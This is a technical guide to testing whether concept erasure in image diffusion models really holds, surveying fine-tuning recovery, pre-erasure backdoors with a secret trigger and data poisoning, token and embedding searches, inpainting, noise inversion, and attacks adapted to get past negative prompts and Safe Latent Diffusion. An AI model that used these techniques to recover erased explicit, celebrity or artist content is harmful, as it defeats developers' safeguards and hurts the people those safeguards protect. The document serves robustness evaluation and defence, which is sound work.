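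| | 100 celebrities | Automobiles, ships and birds |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

A model can't learn one person's face from pictures of other people, so the celebrity results are strong evidence that the faces were still in the weights. The object results for SalUn are weaker evidence, because the method had barely erased the objects. In another test, with ten erased celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures brought back some of what MACE had suppressed. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that some fine-tuned models drew an erased object when prompted for something else, such as an automobile in response to "airplane".

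UCE models hardly changed in this test, but Pham and colleagues recovered most object classes from them with a word-vector search, and DreamBooth recovered them too. UCE probably held up here because it firmly redirects the concept's name, and training on other names does not push the model to undo this. Unrelated fine-tuning can therefore provide evidence that a concept was not removed, but it cannot show that one was, since another method might still recover it.

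Training on other pictures can undo an erasure, and Yuan and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the erasure was trained. In their account, a fully trained model sits near a low point of its training loss. The erasure pushes the weights away from that point, while a second term, which protects the model's other abilities, keeps them close to it. Because the erasing term never settles, the weights end up on a slope of the training loss, and ordinary training carries them back down to where they started.

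Their remedy, DiMUM, pairs the concept's name with pictures of other things and trains on these pairs with the ordinary loss, so that the weights can settle at a new minimum. They used DiMUM and two other methods, ESD and SalUn, to erase Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the resulting models on pictures in other styles. With 1,000 steps of erasure, the style came back in every image for ESD, in 78% for SalUn and in 17% for DiMUM. With 2,000 steps, the figures were 98%, 39% and 2%. They generated the fine-tuning pictures with the original model, assuming that an erased model would produce equally good ones.

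DiMUM also held up better, though not completely, in small models trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on the preserved pictures brought back between 2.8% and 25.2% of images of the erased class after 20,000 steps of DiMUM, compared with 18.7% to 81.3% for SalUn. These are the highest figures reached during 60,000 steps of fine-tuning, three times as many as the erasure took. The success test used the concept's name, which DiMUM deliberately ties to other pictures. As with UCE, a good result could therefore reflect a lasting new meaning for the name.

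There is also a theoretical argument that some return is unavoidable. For a simplified linear model, Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a lower bound on the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls within the erased concept's subspace $\mathcal C$:

$$\|P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\|_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S})$$

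$P_{\mathcal C}$ and $P_{\mathcal S}$ project onto the concept's subspace and the subspace spanned by the fine-tuning gradients, and $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$. The paper concludes that any overlap between the two subspaces is enough to bring the concept back. The experiments are better evidence than the bound, which does not support so strong a conclusion. The smallest eigenvalue, $\gamma$, is zero if the fine-tuning gradients include even one direction with no overlap, and the bound then allows a gradient of zero.

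If a hosted service doesn't offer fine-tuning, testers can fairly assume that an attacker can't change the model's weights. If anyone can download the model, a claim that a concept is gone should at least hold after ordinary fine-tuning on images unrelated to the concept. Testers who fine-tune on pictures of the concept itself also need to compare the results with those from a model that never learned it.

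### An attacker who acts before the erasure

All the attackers so far begin with an erased model. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025) considers one who tampers with the model before the erasure. This attacker ties a secret trigger to a concept that someone is likely to erase later, then publishes the model. A well-meaning developer downloads it, erases the concept and checks that prompting with the concept's name no longer produces it. Anyone who knows the trigger can still generate the concept by typing the trigger into a prompt. In the main experiments, the trigger was the meaningless string "rhWPpSuE".

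The most persistent version trains the whole denoising network to treat the trigger as the concept. It minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\dagger)\|^2$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the altered ones, $c_e$ for the concept's name and $\dagger$ for the trigger. Two more terms keep the model's responses to other concepts and to an empty prompt unchanged. Another version needs no access to the weights. The attacker publishes pictures of the concept with captions that contain the trigger, and waits for someone to train on them.

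Braun and colleagues tested six erasure methods on CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows the percentage of images that a classifier assigned to the erased class. Chance is about 10%.

| | Name, after the deep backdoor | Trigger, after the deep backdoor | Trigger, after data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 25.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |
| ESD | 16.3 | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| MACE | 19.2 | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| RECE | 11.7 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
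| Receler | 14.1 | 34.9 | 39.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.3 | 61.6 | 28.4 |

The deep backdoor averaged 71.6%. Its success rate for celebrities was highest against UCE, at 82.5%. For explicit content, it increased the number of exposed body parts detected by up to 16 times, with the largest increase against RECE. Adversarial training gave uneven protection. Receler did best on objects, while RECE did no better than UCE. Simpler backdoors sometimes did well against methods that edit the same part of the model. One that alters only the text encoder mostly failed on objects but reached 82.8% against AdvUnlearn, which also edits the text encoder.

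The data-poisoning result should be read with some caution. Braun and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 100,000 steps on a data set in which 1% of the samples were poisoned. An attacker might be able to poison 1% of a small collection but would find that much harder in one with billions of pictures. The poisoning also failed in some cases, such as against AdvUnlearn for celebrities, where its success rate was 0.32%.

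Defenders can sometimes detect these backdoors. A tool that monitors the network's activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from clean ones fairly well, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the weights with a clean copy exposed a backdoor in the cross-attention layers but worked less well on the deep one, and it requires a copy that the developer trusts. A tester should therefore record exactly which copy of the model the developer started from and where it came from. Without a trusted source, even the claim that no text prompt works holds only if nobody has planted a trigger.

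### Two ways to word a claim

Here is a claim that is too broad:

> Our method permanently removes churches from Stable Diffusion.

The claim that a method "permanently removes" churches from an image generator doesn't name the model version, define what counts as a church or specify an attacker. "Permanently" implies that fine-tuning won't bring churches back, and "removes" implies that nothing is left in the weights. Even a thousand prompts that fail to produce a church would be weak evidence for this claim, because a single learned word vector that produces one would refute it.

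A bounded version could look like this, with an unnamed method and invented figures:

> We applied method M, with its published settings, to the developers' released Stable Diffusion 1.4 weights. We aimed to erase churches, including chapels and cathedrals, as defined in our labelling guide. We claim that users of a hosted service who can enter only text will rarely obtain an image of a church. Our test attacker knows the method and can search for prompts using a copy of the erased weights, but must enter the result as text. Each attack may use 1,000 optimisation steps and ten seeds per test case. At least one attack in our suite produced a church in 6 of 200 test cases. We make no claim about uploaded pictures, learned word vectors, chosen starting noise, fine-tuned copies or models from other sources.

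The claim covers nonsense tokens as well as readable prompts, but not every text embedding. A critic who finds a better token string within the same budget has refuted the claim or at least raised the rate. Learning a word vector shows something useful about the model but doesn't contradict the claim. The claim also offers no assurance to an artist whose style is at stake in a downloadable model.

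## Second step: choosing attacks for every input channel

A user can give an image generator a prompt and, depending on the software, may also be able to load a new word vector, upload a picture, choose the starting noise or change how the sampler runs. Each of these is an input channel. A tester has to decide which channels the claim covers and attack each one separately, because a model that withstands a strong attack on one channel can still fail a simple test on another.

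The best evidence for this comes from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artistic styles as the concepts. Besides plain prompts, they ran these tests:

- **Optimised tokens.** They ran UnlearnDiffAtk, the token search of Zhang and colleagues, on each erased model.
- **Learned vector.** They used Textual Inversion to fit a new word to 100 pictures of the concept in 3,000 steps.
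- **Completion.** The original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model did the rest.
- **Added noise.** The sampler added extra random noise after every step, and CLIP chose the best of 24 images.

The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier labeled as the erased object. The last column shows how often the erased models drew other concepts correctly, so higher is better there.

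| | Name | Optimised tokens | Learned vector | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
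| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The project page for *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* concludes that "no single evaluation reveals the full picture". A tester who ran only the token search on RECE would find the erased object in 7.2% of images and might call the method robust, although a learned vector brought the object back in 58.2%. STEREO did well against both text-side attacks but drew the erased object in 21.2% of images that the original model had begun. The paper considers Textual Inversion the strongest test overall, but it was the strongest against only three of the seven methods. Completion worked best against ESD-u and STEREO, the token search worked best against gradient ascent, and the token search and added noise were about equally effective against Task Vector.

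The columns can't be used to rank the channels by danger, because the tests had different limits. The token search took so much computation that the researchers ran it on only 30 prompts per concept, with 40 optimisation steps per sample, while the noise test allowed 24 attempts per prompt. The 7.2% figure for RECE and optimised tokens isn't conclusive either, because Xiang and colleagues often succeeded with the same kind of search.

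### Ordinary language

Ordinary prompts need only a text box. If one produces the concept, the claim that no readable prompt works is false. To test for "church", a tester can use a near-synonym such as "chapel", describe a stone building with a steeple and a wedding party at the door, name a specific kind of church, or add details to the name.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark of prompts that name narrower kinds of a concept or add details to it. SEE covers 79 objects from the COCO photograph collection, sorted into 11 broad categories such as "vehicle" and "food". Each object is combined with up to one size, one colour and one material, chosen from three of each, which gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images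 per prompt.

After an object was erased, between 23% (RECE) and 34% (SPM) of the images for that object and its variants still showed it, compared with 93% before. These figures were measured with CLIP, and results from three vision-language models were within three percentage points of them. Erasure became less effective as the prompt moved further from the erased word. For example, models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". Some of the apparent success is probably general damage to the models, because the share of correct images for everything outside the erased set also fell, from 92% to between 53% and 67%.

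Erasing a whole category hardly worked. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, bicycles and their variants still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images, depending on the erasure method, compared with 96% for the original model. The paper reports eight categories in which the figure stayed above 80% with every method, though its table shows seven. Erasure worked best for kitchen and indoor objects, but the figure was still between 57% and 66%.

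A generated car is evidence that an erasure of "vehicle" failed only if the written definition of the concept includes cars. Most readers of such a claim will expect the definition to include them, and the category results show that testers can't assume erasing "vehicle" also erases cars.

SEE also includes prompts that combine the erased object with another one, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. The attribute often ended up on the wrong object, so that the plant turned blue. This happened in 35% of the original model's images and in 52% to 61% of the erased models' images. The increase doesn't refute a claim about couches, but it is a side effect that a tester who looks only for couches would miss.

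COCO has no churches or French horns, so a tester working with those classes has to write a new list with the same structure. The developer should not see the list until the erasure is complete. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the 63 variants of an object one after another suppressed the object better than erasing them all at once. A developer could therefore improve a SEE score by training on its prompts, and the score would then be weak evidence about other wordings.

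### Optimised tokens and learned vectors

A token search looks for a string that fits in the text box and still makes the model generate the concept. The most effective searches need the erased model's weights, but anyone with access to the text box can use the string they find. Finding such a string refutes the claim that no text embedding can produce the concept. If the string is nonsense, however, it doesn't refute the weaker claim that no readable prompt can.

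A vector search can use points between the token embeddings. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) calls this a critical vulnerability of current methods. The tester should learn the vector on the erased model, because a vector learned on the original model can make an erasure look much stronger than it is, as Weng and colleagues found for Receler.

A token search is still useful alongside a vector search, even though every token is also a vector. On the gradient-ascent models, the optimised tokens produced the erased object in 6.5% of images, compared with 0.6% for the learned vector. A likely reason is that UnlearnDiffAtk adjusts several tokens separately for each prompt, while Textual Inversion learns one vector for the whole concept. Both searches can also get stuck at poor solutions, possibly different ones.

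A tester's choice of attacks depends partly on how the developer trained the model. STEREO uses Textual Inversion during training to find embeddings that bring the concept back, so the 6.3% in the table measures resistance to an attack very similar to the one it trained against. The completion test, which STEREO did not use in training, gave a figure more than three times as high.

### Image context

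Many services let users edit or extend a picture, and an erased model may reproduce the concept from the picture even if text prompts no longer produce it. Tests on this channel can refute the claim that no input produces the concept. They can't refute claims about text prompts alone, and testers can leave them out for a hosted service that doesn't accept picture uploads.

In an inpainting test, the tester masks part of a picture of the concept and has the erased model fill the gap. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* covers the centre of each 512 by 512 pixel picture with a white square 225 pixels on a side. It then measures the result with a classifier on the whole picture and with CLIP on the masked area alone.

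| | Classifier, whole picture (%) | CLIP score, masked area |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.7 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 69.1 | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1 | 26.8 |
| ESD-u | 68.5 | 23.9 |
| RECE | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Task Vector | 66.8 | 25.9 |
| STEREO | 63.8 | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7 | 24.8 |

The masked square covers only 19% of the picture, and the classifier also scores the 81% that the original model generated, so its figures alone can make every erasure look like a bad failure. For example, it would still label a picture as a church if the middle were filled with a blank wall. The CLIP score avoids this problem by covering only the masked area, and it changes the ranking. ESD-u does nearly as badly as UCE on the classifier but has the second-lowest CLIP score. However, CLIP scores measure general resemblance to the concept's name and don't give a success rate.

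A tester who wants a success rate from inpainting should hide the known part of the picture from the classifier. Alternatively, the tester can run the classifier on the same pictures with the gap left blank or filled with something unrelated, and subtract the rate at which it still recognises the concept. The mask also has to cover something distinctive, because a generator can fill the middle of a parachute's canopy by doing little more than continuing the stripes.

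The completion test starts from a picture that is still mostly noise. The tester needs the original model for the first few steps and a way to pass the half-finished latent to the erased model. The test resembles ordinary image-to-image editing, which also starts from a noisy version of a picture and denoises it. RECALL, Liu and colleagues' picture-based attack, exploits image-to-image editing by supplying an optimised picture.

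As with inpainting, the input contains part of the answer, since the original model may have settled the layout after ten steps. But the layout doesn't determine the result. The gradient-ascent models completed only 3.2% of such half-finished pictures as the erased object, although their poor results on other concepts suggest that general damage may be part of the reason. Testing from several starting points helps show the extent of the problem. STEREO's figure rose from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten, so a test at five steps alone would have missed most of it.

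### Starting noise

Like Weng and colleagues in their latent tests, a tester can search for starting noise that makes the erased model redraw a photograph of the erased concept, such as a church. This requires the model's weights and the photograph, and it tests the claim that no input can make the model produce the concept.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, ran this test on nine erasure methods and six concepts, including church, parachute and tench. They inverted each picture in 50 steps, refining the estimate at each one, and used the picture's caption as the prompt, which TINA later left out. They then checked how closely the model reproduced the picture and how plausible the starting noise was.

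The question of plausibility is important because a user who draws noise at random will never meet a very improbable draw. For a latent $z$ with $k$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood under standard normal noise is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_i^2$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has $k=16{,}384$, and a random draw gives about 23,300. Rusanovsky and colleagues computed this value for the inverted pictures of the erased concept, $E$, and for ordinary COCO pictures, $R$. They compared both sets of values with those of real random noise, $\mathcal N$:

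$$d(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one histogram has to shift to match another. A successful erasure should make $d$ large, because it should push the concept's pictures towards improbable noise without moving other pictures.

The erased models behaved almost exactly like the original. For church, a detector found the concept in 96% of the reproduced pictures, both for all seven methods tested on it and for the original model. The value of $d$ ranged from 1.78 to 2.17 for the erased models and was 2.06 for the original. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods don't truly erase concepts. They also found at least ten well-separated starting points for each of a handful of pictures, so blocking one would not fix the problem.

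The near-identical numbers are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, though it may still be right. If the sampler takes small enough steps, it can be run backward from any picture to starting noise that reproduces it, regardless of what the network has learned. This works even for pictures of things the model has never seen, so good reproduction can't by itself show that a concept survived. All eight models, erased or not, reproduced the tench pictures with the same average accuracy (31.41 decibels), probably because accuracy is limited by the encoder and decoder, which erasure doesn't normally change.

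More therefore depends on whether the starting noise is plausible, but the formula for plausibility uses only the vector's length. Starting noise containing a faint outline of the church would count as plausible if its length were right. Rusanovsky and colleagues themselves show that an all-zero latent has the highest possible likelihood but produces a poor picture.

They did consider whether inversion might be too powerful. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, inverted the scrambled picture on a model with "church" erased, and put the patches of the result back in order. The classifier's confidence that the picture showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, while the picture's CLIP similarity to "church" fell by only 10%. The starting noise was also less plausible (23,890 against 23,050 for the intact picture), and the reproduction was worse. So the measure distinguishes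 a natural picture from a scrambled one, but we don't know whether it would distinguish a concept that a model has lost from one it has kept. Testing that would require a model that never learned about churches.

An inversion test is therefore most useful for comparing models. It would be a good sign for the erasure if the erased model needed clearly less plausible noise than the original to reproduce pictures of churches, but not other pictures. If the two models' scores match, the erasure may have failed, or the test may be unable to detect its effect.

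### Added noise during sampling

The noise test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the sampler. After each denoising step, it adds some noise back:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=(\tilde x_t-\alpha\,\epsilon_D)+\eta\,\epsilon$$

The bracket is the ordinary sampling step, which removes a share $\alpha$ of the model's predicted noise $\epsilon_D$ from the current latent $\tilde x_t$. The last term adds fresh random noise $\epsilon$, scaled by $\eta$. When $\eta=0$, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole path and the final picture. A larger $\eta$ changes the path randomly at every step. If the erasure only redirected the usual path away from churches, a randomly changed path may reach a region where the model still draws them.

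The researchers tried six values of $\eta$ between 1.0 and 1.85, each with four small adjustments to the noise, which gave 24 images per prompt. Values above 1.85 produced images too noisy to use. The test involves no optimisation and no example picture, so it can succeed where a gradient search gets stuck. In some cases, it brought a church back in STEREO and gradient-ascent models using the same prompt and seed for which both text-side searches had failed. However, its average against STEREO and gradient ascent was under 3%.

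The paper's appendix includes a comparison that matters more in practice, between the noise test and DDPM, a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise by design.

| Images showing the erased concept (%) | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deterministic sampler | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Standard random sampler (DDPM) | 13.0 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Added noise | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |

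Many programs let users change the sampler, and here that alone brought back an erased concept in 13% to 20% of images. For UCE, the sampler change accounts for most of the rise. Part of the further gain from the added noise may come from choosing the best of 24 images. Testers should at least run their plain prompts with every sampler the user can select.

The paper also sketches a proof that adding noise gives the concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the model retains some trace of the concept, so it isn't evidence that a trace remains. The conference version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* adds a probe that uses a classifier to guide sampling. This probe needs more care because the classifier has information about what the concept looks like and could supply some of what the model has lost.

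### Which channels a claim requires

Each row of this table includes the tests in the rows above it.

| Claim | Tests to add |
|---|---|
| The concept's name no longer works | Plain prompts with many seeds and every available sampler |
| No readable prompt works | Synonyms, descriptions, narrower kinds and added details |
| No text embedding works | Optimised tokens and vectors learned on the erased model |
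| No input of any kind works | Inpainting, half-finished images, chosen starting noise and added sampling noise |
| The knowledge is no longer in the weights | Fine-tuning, with a comparison model that never knew the concept |

A tester checking the claim about the weights may also want to look inside the network. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audits erased models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. These features may show where a trace of the concept remains, but a generated image is easier to interpret.

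The tester can skip most of these tests for a hosted service that accepts only text. If users can't upload pictures, load vectors or set the starting noise, attacks on those channels don't contradict a claim about what users can obtain. The tester should still search for optimised tokens, using a copy of the weights even if users have none, because anyone can paste a string that someone else has found. The exclusions should follow from what the service permits, including through its programming interface, and they no longer hold if the operator adds a picture editor. An operator may still want to run the vector test privately, because a successful attack would suggest that a better token search might be worthwhile.

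It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute. Plain prompts and completions take one image each and the noise test takes 24, while the learned vector took 3,000 optimisation steps for each concept. With UCE, the completion test after five steps produced the erased object in 42.7% of images, so a tester could have rejected a claim that the erasure holds for all inputs without running any search. The simpler tests can also show when a search was too weak. Added noise did better than the token search against both variants of ESD, so a tester should suspect that the search was given too little compute.

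The tester should continue even if a method passes the tests that take little compute. STEREO produced the erased object in 0.0% of images when prompted with its name, 1.1% with added noise and 3.2% with completion after five steps, but 21.2% with completion after ten. The tester should therefore fix the full list of tests before seeing any results and stop early only if the claim has already failed. When comparing several methods, the tester should run the whole list on each one, because stopping at the first successful attack would leave some methods without scores that the others have.

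## Third step: fitting the attack to the method and checking that it works

Testers usually start from published attack code written for particular erasure methods. On a different method, it may fail for reasons unrelated to that method's robustness. The tester has to find the part of the new method that the attack doesn't account for, adapt the attack to handle it, and then check that the adapted attack works at all.

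### A search that left out the defence

With ordinary Textual Inversion, Pham and colleagues recovered most concepts from the five methods that change the weights, but not from the negative prompt or Safe Latent Diffusion. The formulas show why. Ordinary Textual Inversion looks for the word vector $v$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)\big\|^2$$

where $c_v$ is the embedding of a prompt that contains the new word. This loss depends on the weights and the prompt but not on the guidance formula, and the negative prompt changes only the guidance formula. On a model protected by a negative prompt, the search therefore does exactly what it would do on unprotected Stable Diffusion, and finds the same vector. The tester has in effect replayed an attack on the original model.

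With a negative prompt $c$ in place (say, "church"), the sampler uses this prediction for a prompt containing the learned word:

$$N_v=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+\alpha\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big]$$

If the search has gone well, the learned word and "church" lead to about the same prediction. The bracket is then close to zero, so the guidance scale $\alpha$ has almost nothing to amplify. Only a weak pull towards churches remains, roughly what a user gets by typing "church". In the tests by Pham and colleagues, this pull produced a church in 25.4% of images.

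The adapted attack aims at the prediction that ordinary guidance would have made for the concept:

$$G=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big],\qquad \min_v\;\mathbb E\,\|G-N_v\|^2$$

The photographs of churches still supply the noisy latents $z_t$, but the true noise $\epsilon$ no longer appears in the loss. Both predictions come from the same weights, so the attacker doesn't need a second model. Setting $N_v$ equal to $G$ and solving for the learned word's prediction shows what the search is looking for:

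$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\Big(2-\frac1\alpha\Big)\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

At the usual scale of 7.5, the factor in front of the bracket is 1.87, so the learned word has to shift the prediction almost twice as far as "church" does. The ordinary loss would not produce such a vector, because it penalises predictions that overshoot the real noise.

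Safe Latent Diffusion needs the same change but adds a complication. Its sampler subtracts a safety term $\gamma_t$ inside the bracket, and this term has momentum:

$$S_v=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s_g\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma_t\big]$$

$$\gamma_t=g_t+s_m m_t,\qquad m_{t+1}=\zeta m_t+(1-\zeta)\gamma_t,\qquad \min_v\;\mathbb E\,\|G-S_v\|^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the part of the safety term that comes from the current latent, $m_t$ is a running average over earlier steps, and $s_m$ and $\zeta$ are settings. Computing $\gamma_t$ exactly at a late step requires running every earlier step and storing the results, which takes too much memory. Pham and colleagues computed the term at only 35 evenly spaced steps and trained on one picture at a time instead of four.

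This worked in most cases against the weak, medium and strong settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. The maximum setting was the hardest to defeat, though it can change an image's whole content. Pham and colleagues noticed that more graphics memory gave a better approximation and a stronger attack, so their limited hardware may explain part of the remaining resistance.

The adapted search brought erased objects back more often, on average, with the negative prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion than with any of the other five methods. A tester who had stopped after the ordinary search would have seen these two as the only robust methods of the seven.

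### What to include and what to go round

The same reasoning applies to other designs. The last column of the table lists the closest theme that Tramèr and colleagues drew from their attacks on classifiers.

| What the method changes | What the attack must include | A way round it | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text encoder | The edited encoder, if the attack has to end in text | Embeddings fed straight to the denoising network, or chosen starting noise | T2: target the part that matters |
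| The cross-attention matrices | The edited matrices | Chosen starting noise with an empty prompt | T1: attack the full defence |
| The guidance during sampling | The steering term, or an approximation of it | A search with steering off, followed by a test with it on | T1: attack a function close to the defence |
| An adapter that acts only on some inputs | The adapter and whatever switches it on | Inputs that leave it switched off | T4: use a consistent loss |
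| Random steps | An average over many random draws | Repeated attempts with new seeds | T5: try other ways to optimise |

Attacks need the least adaptation when the erasure method edits cross-attention, as UCE does. Ordinary Textual Inversion, run on the erased model, already searches for its vector through the edited matrices, so it attacks the full defence without changes.

**Edited text encoders.** An attacker can insert a vector into the model at two points. The invented word of Textual Inversion enters before the encoder's layers, so an edited encoder still processes it. An attacker can also skip the encoder and search for the finished text embedding. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this in some experiments. If a method edits only the encoder, an embedding that produces the erased concept must exist, because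 the denoising network is unchanged and the original encoder's embedding of "church" will still produce churches. Testers can therefore use such a method to check their search over finished embeddings, which is at fault if it finds nothing.

An attack's success depends heavily on which part of the model is edited. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced the adversarially trained method AdvUnlearn, reports much lower attack success rates when the text encoder is edited instead of the U-Net. With the encoder edited, the rate was 21.13% for AdvUnlearn, but only 3.52% for plain ESD, which uses no adversarial training.

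But its image quality was worse, with an FID of 59.10 against 19.34 for AdvUnlearn (lower is better). Some of the low success rate therefore comes from where the edit was made, and some from general damage to the text channel. Like Xiang and colleagues, *SuMa* (2025), which proposes another erasure method, reports that AdvUnlearn remains vulnerable to Concept Inversion. It reports the same for RACE.

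TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) is a newer method of this type. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, pair prompts that contain the concept with harmless versions of the same scene. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two groups apart from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the harmless prompts close to their original encoding. Training uses 250 pairs and takes about five seconds. A bound supports the design:

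$$R_c\;\le\;R_a+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

$R_c$ is the average probability that a prompt with the concept produces that concept, $R_a$ is the same average for harmless prompts, and $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well a classifier can separate the two groups of encodings. The bound applies to an average over prompts from a given distribution, but an attacker searches for the worst prompt. That prompt may have almost no weight in the average, so the bound gives no guarantee against such a search.

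On three published collections of adversarial prompts for nudity, the average success rate fell from 92.58% to 1.14%. Farashah and colleagues also ran attacks on the erased model itself. With ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2 of 50 cases against TEA and 3 of 50 against AdvUnlearn. All these attacks end in text and pass through the edited encoder, so the results are strong evidence about text prompts but don't show whether a learned vector or chosen starting noise would bring the concept back.

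Farashah and colleagues also moved encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev, a model from another developer. Without further training, this lowered the average success rate there from 66.24% to 24.51%. Being able to swap encoders this easily helps defenders, but it also lets a user undo the erasure by putting the original encoders back, as with S-GRACE.

Some methods add **adapters**, small modules that act only when the concept seems to be present. GLoCE, one of the methods in the TEA comparison, adds one module per concept to the denoising network, with a gate that should stay closed for similar concepts. This preserves other images well. With ten celebrities erased, 5.2% of images made with their names were still recognisable, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 38% of cases.

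That attack did not target the gate. An attack that targets it would need a loss that rewards both producing the concept and keeping the gate closed, as Carlini and Wagner's combined function did for a classifier and its detector. A loss that covers only one of these can improve without bringing the attack closer to success. If the gate is a hard threshold, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the tester needs a smooth substitute for the backward pass.

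Receler's adapters also sit in the denoising network. Braun and colleagues describe a regularisation term that confines the erasure to tokens with high attention values for the concept. A tester could therefore try inputs that spread the concept over several tokens, none of which gets much attention. An ablation in the TEA paper makes this idea more plausible. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that name the concept, the success rate on one prompt collection rose from 1.20% to 28.30%. They explain that the encoder's attention layers also carry information about the concept to the surrounding words. Ablations like this are a good source of attack ideas because they show which parts of a method make it robust.

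If a method draws fresh random numbers during generation, as IRECE does when it refills part of the latent, an attack can succeed on one draw and fail on the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several draws. Searches on diffusion models are noisy even without such a defence, so a candidate can look better than the last one by luck. Beerens and colleagues avoid this by comparing candidates on the same fixed set of noisy images. The final test should still use new seeds.

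### Telling a robust model from a weak attack

Beerens and colleagues give a good example of attacks that were too weak. Their attack, RECORD, uses the same loss as Prompting4Debugging (P4D), so the two differ mainly in how they search. RECORD starts from random tokens and visits the positions in random order. At each position, it uses gradients to select promising replacements from the whole vocabulary, computes the loss for each, and keeps the best one if it improves on the current token.

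The table shows success rates in per cent on six models with "church" erased.

| | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.2 | 4.8 | 24.6 | 75.2 |
| EraseDiff | 2.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 61.2 |
| SalUn | 4.4 | 5.4 | 28.8 | 71.4 |
| Scissorhands | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| SPM | 84.6 | 22.8 | 51.6 | 92.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.6 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 57.0 |

A tester who had run only UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D on AdvUnlearn would have reported a success rate of at most 7%. RECORD reached 57% with the same kind of input.

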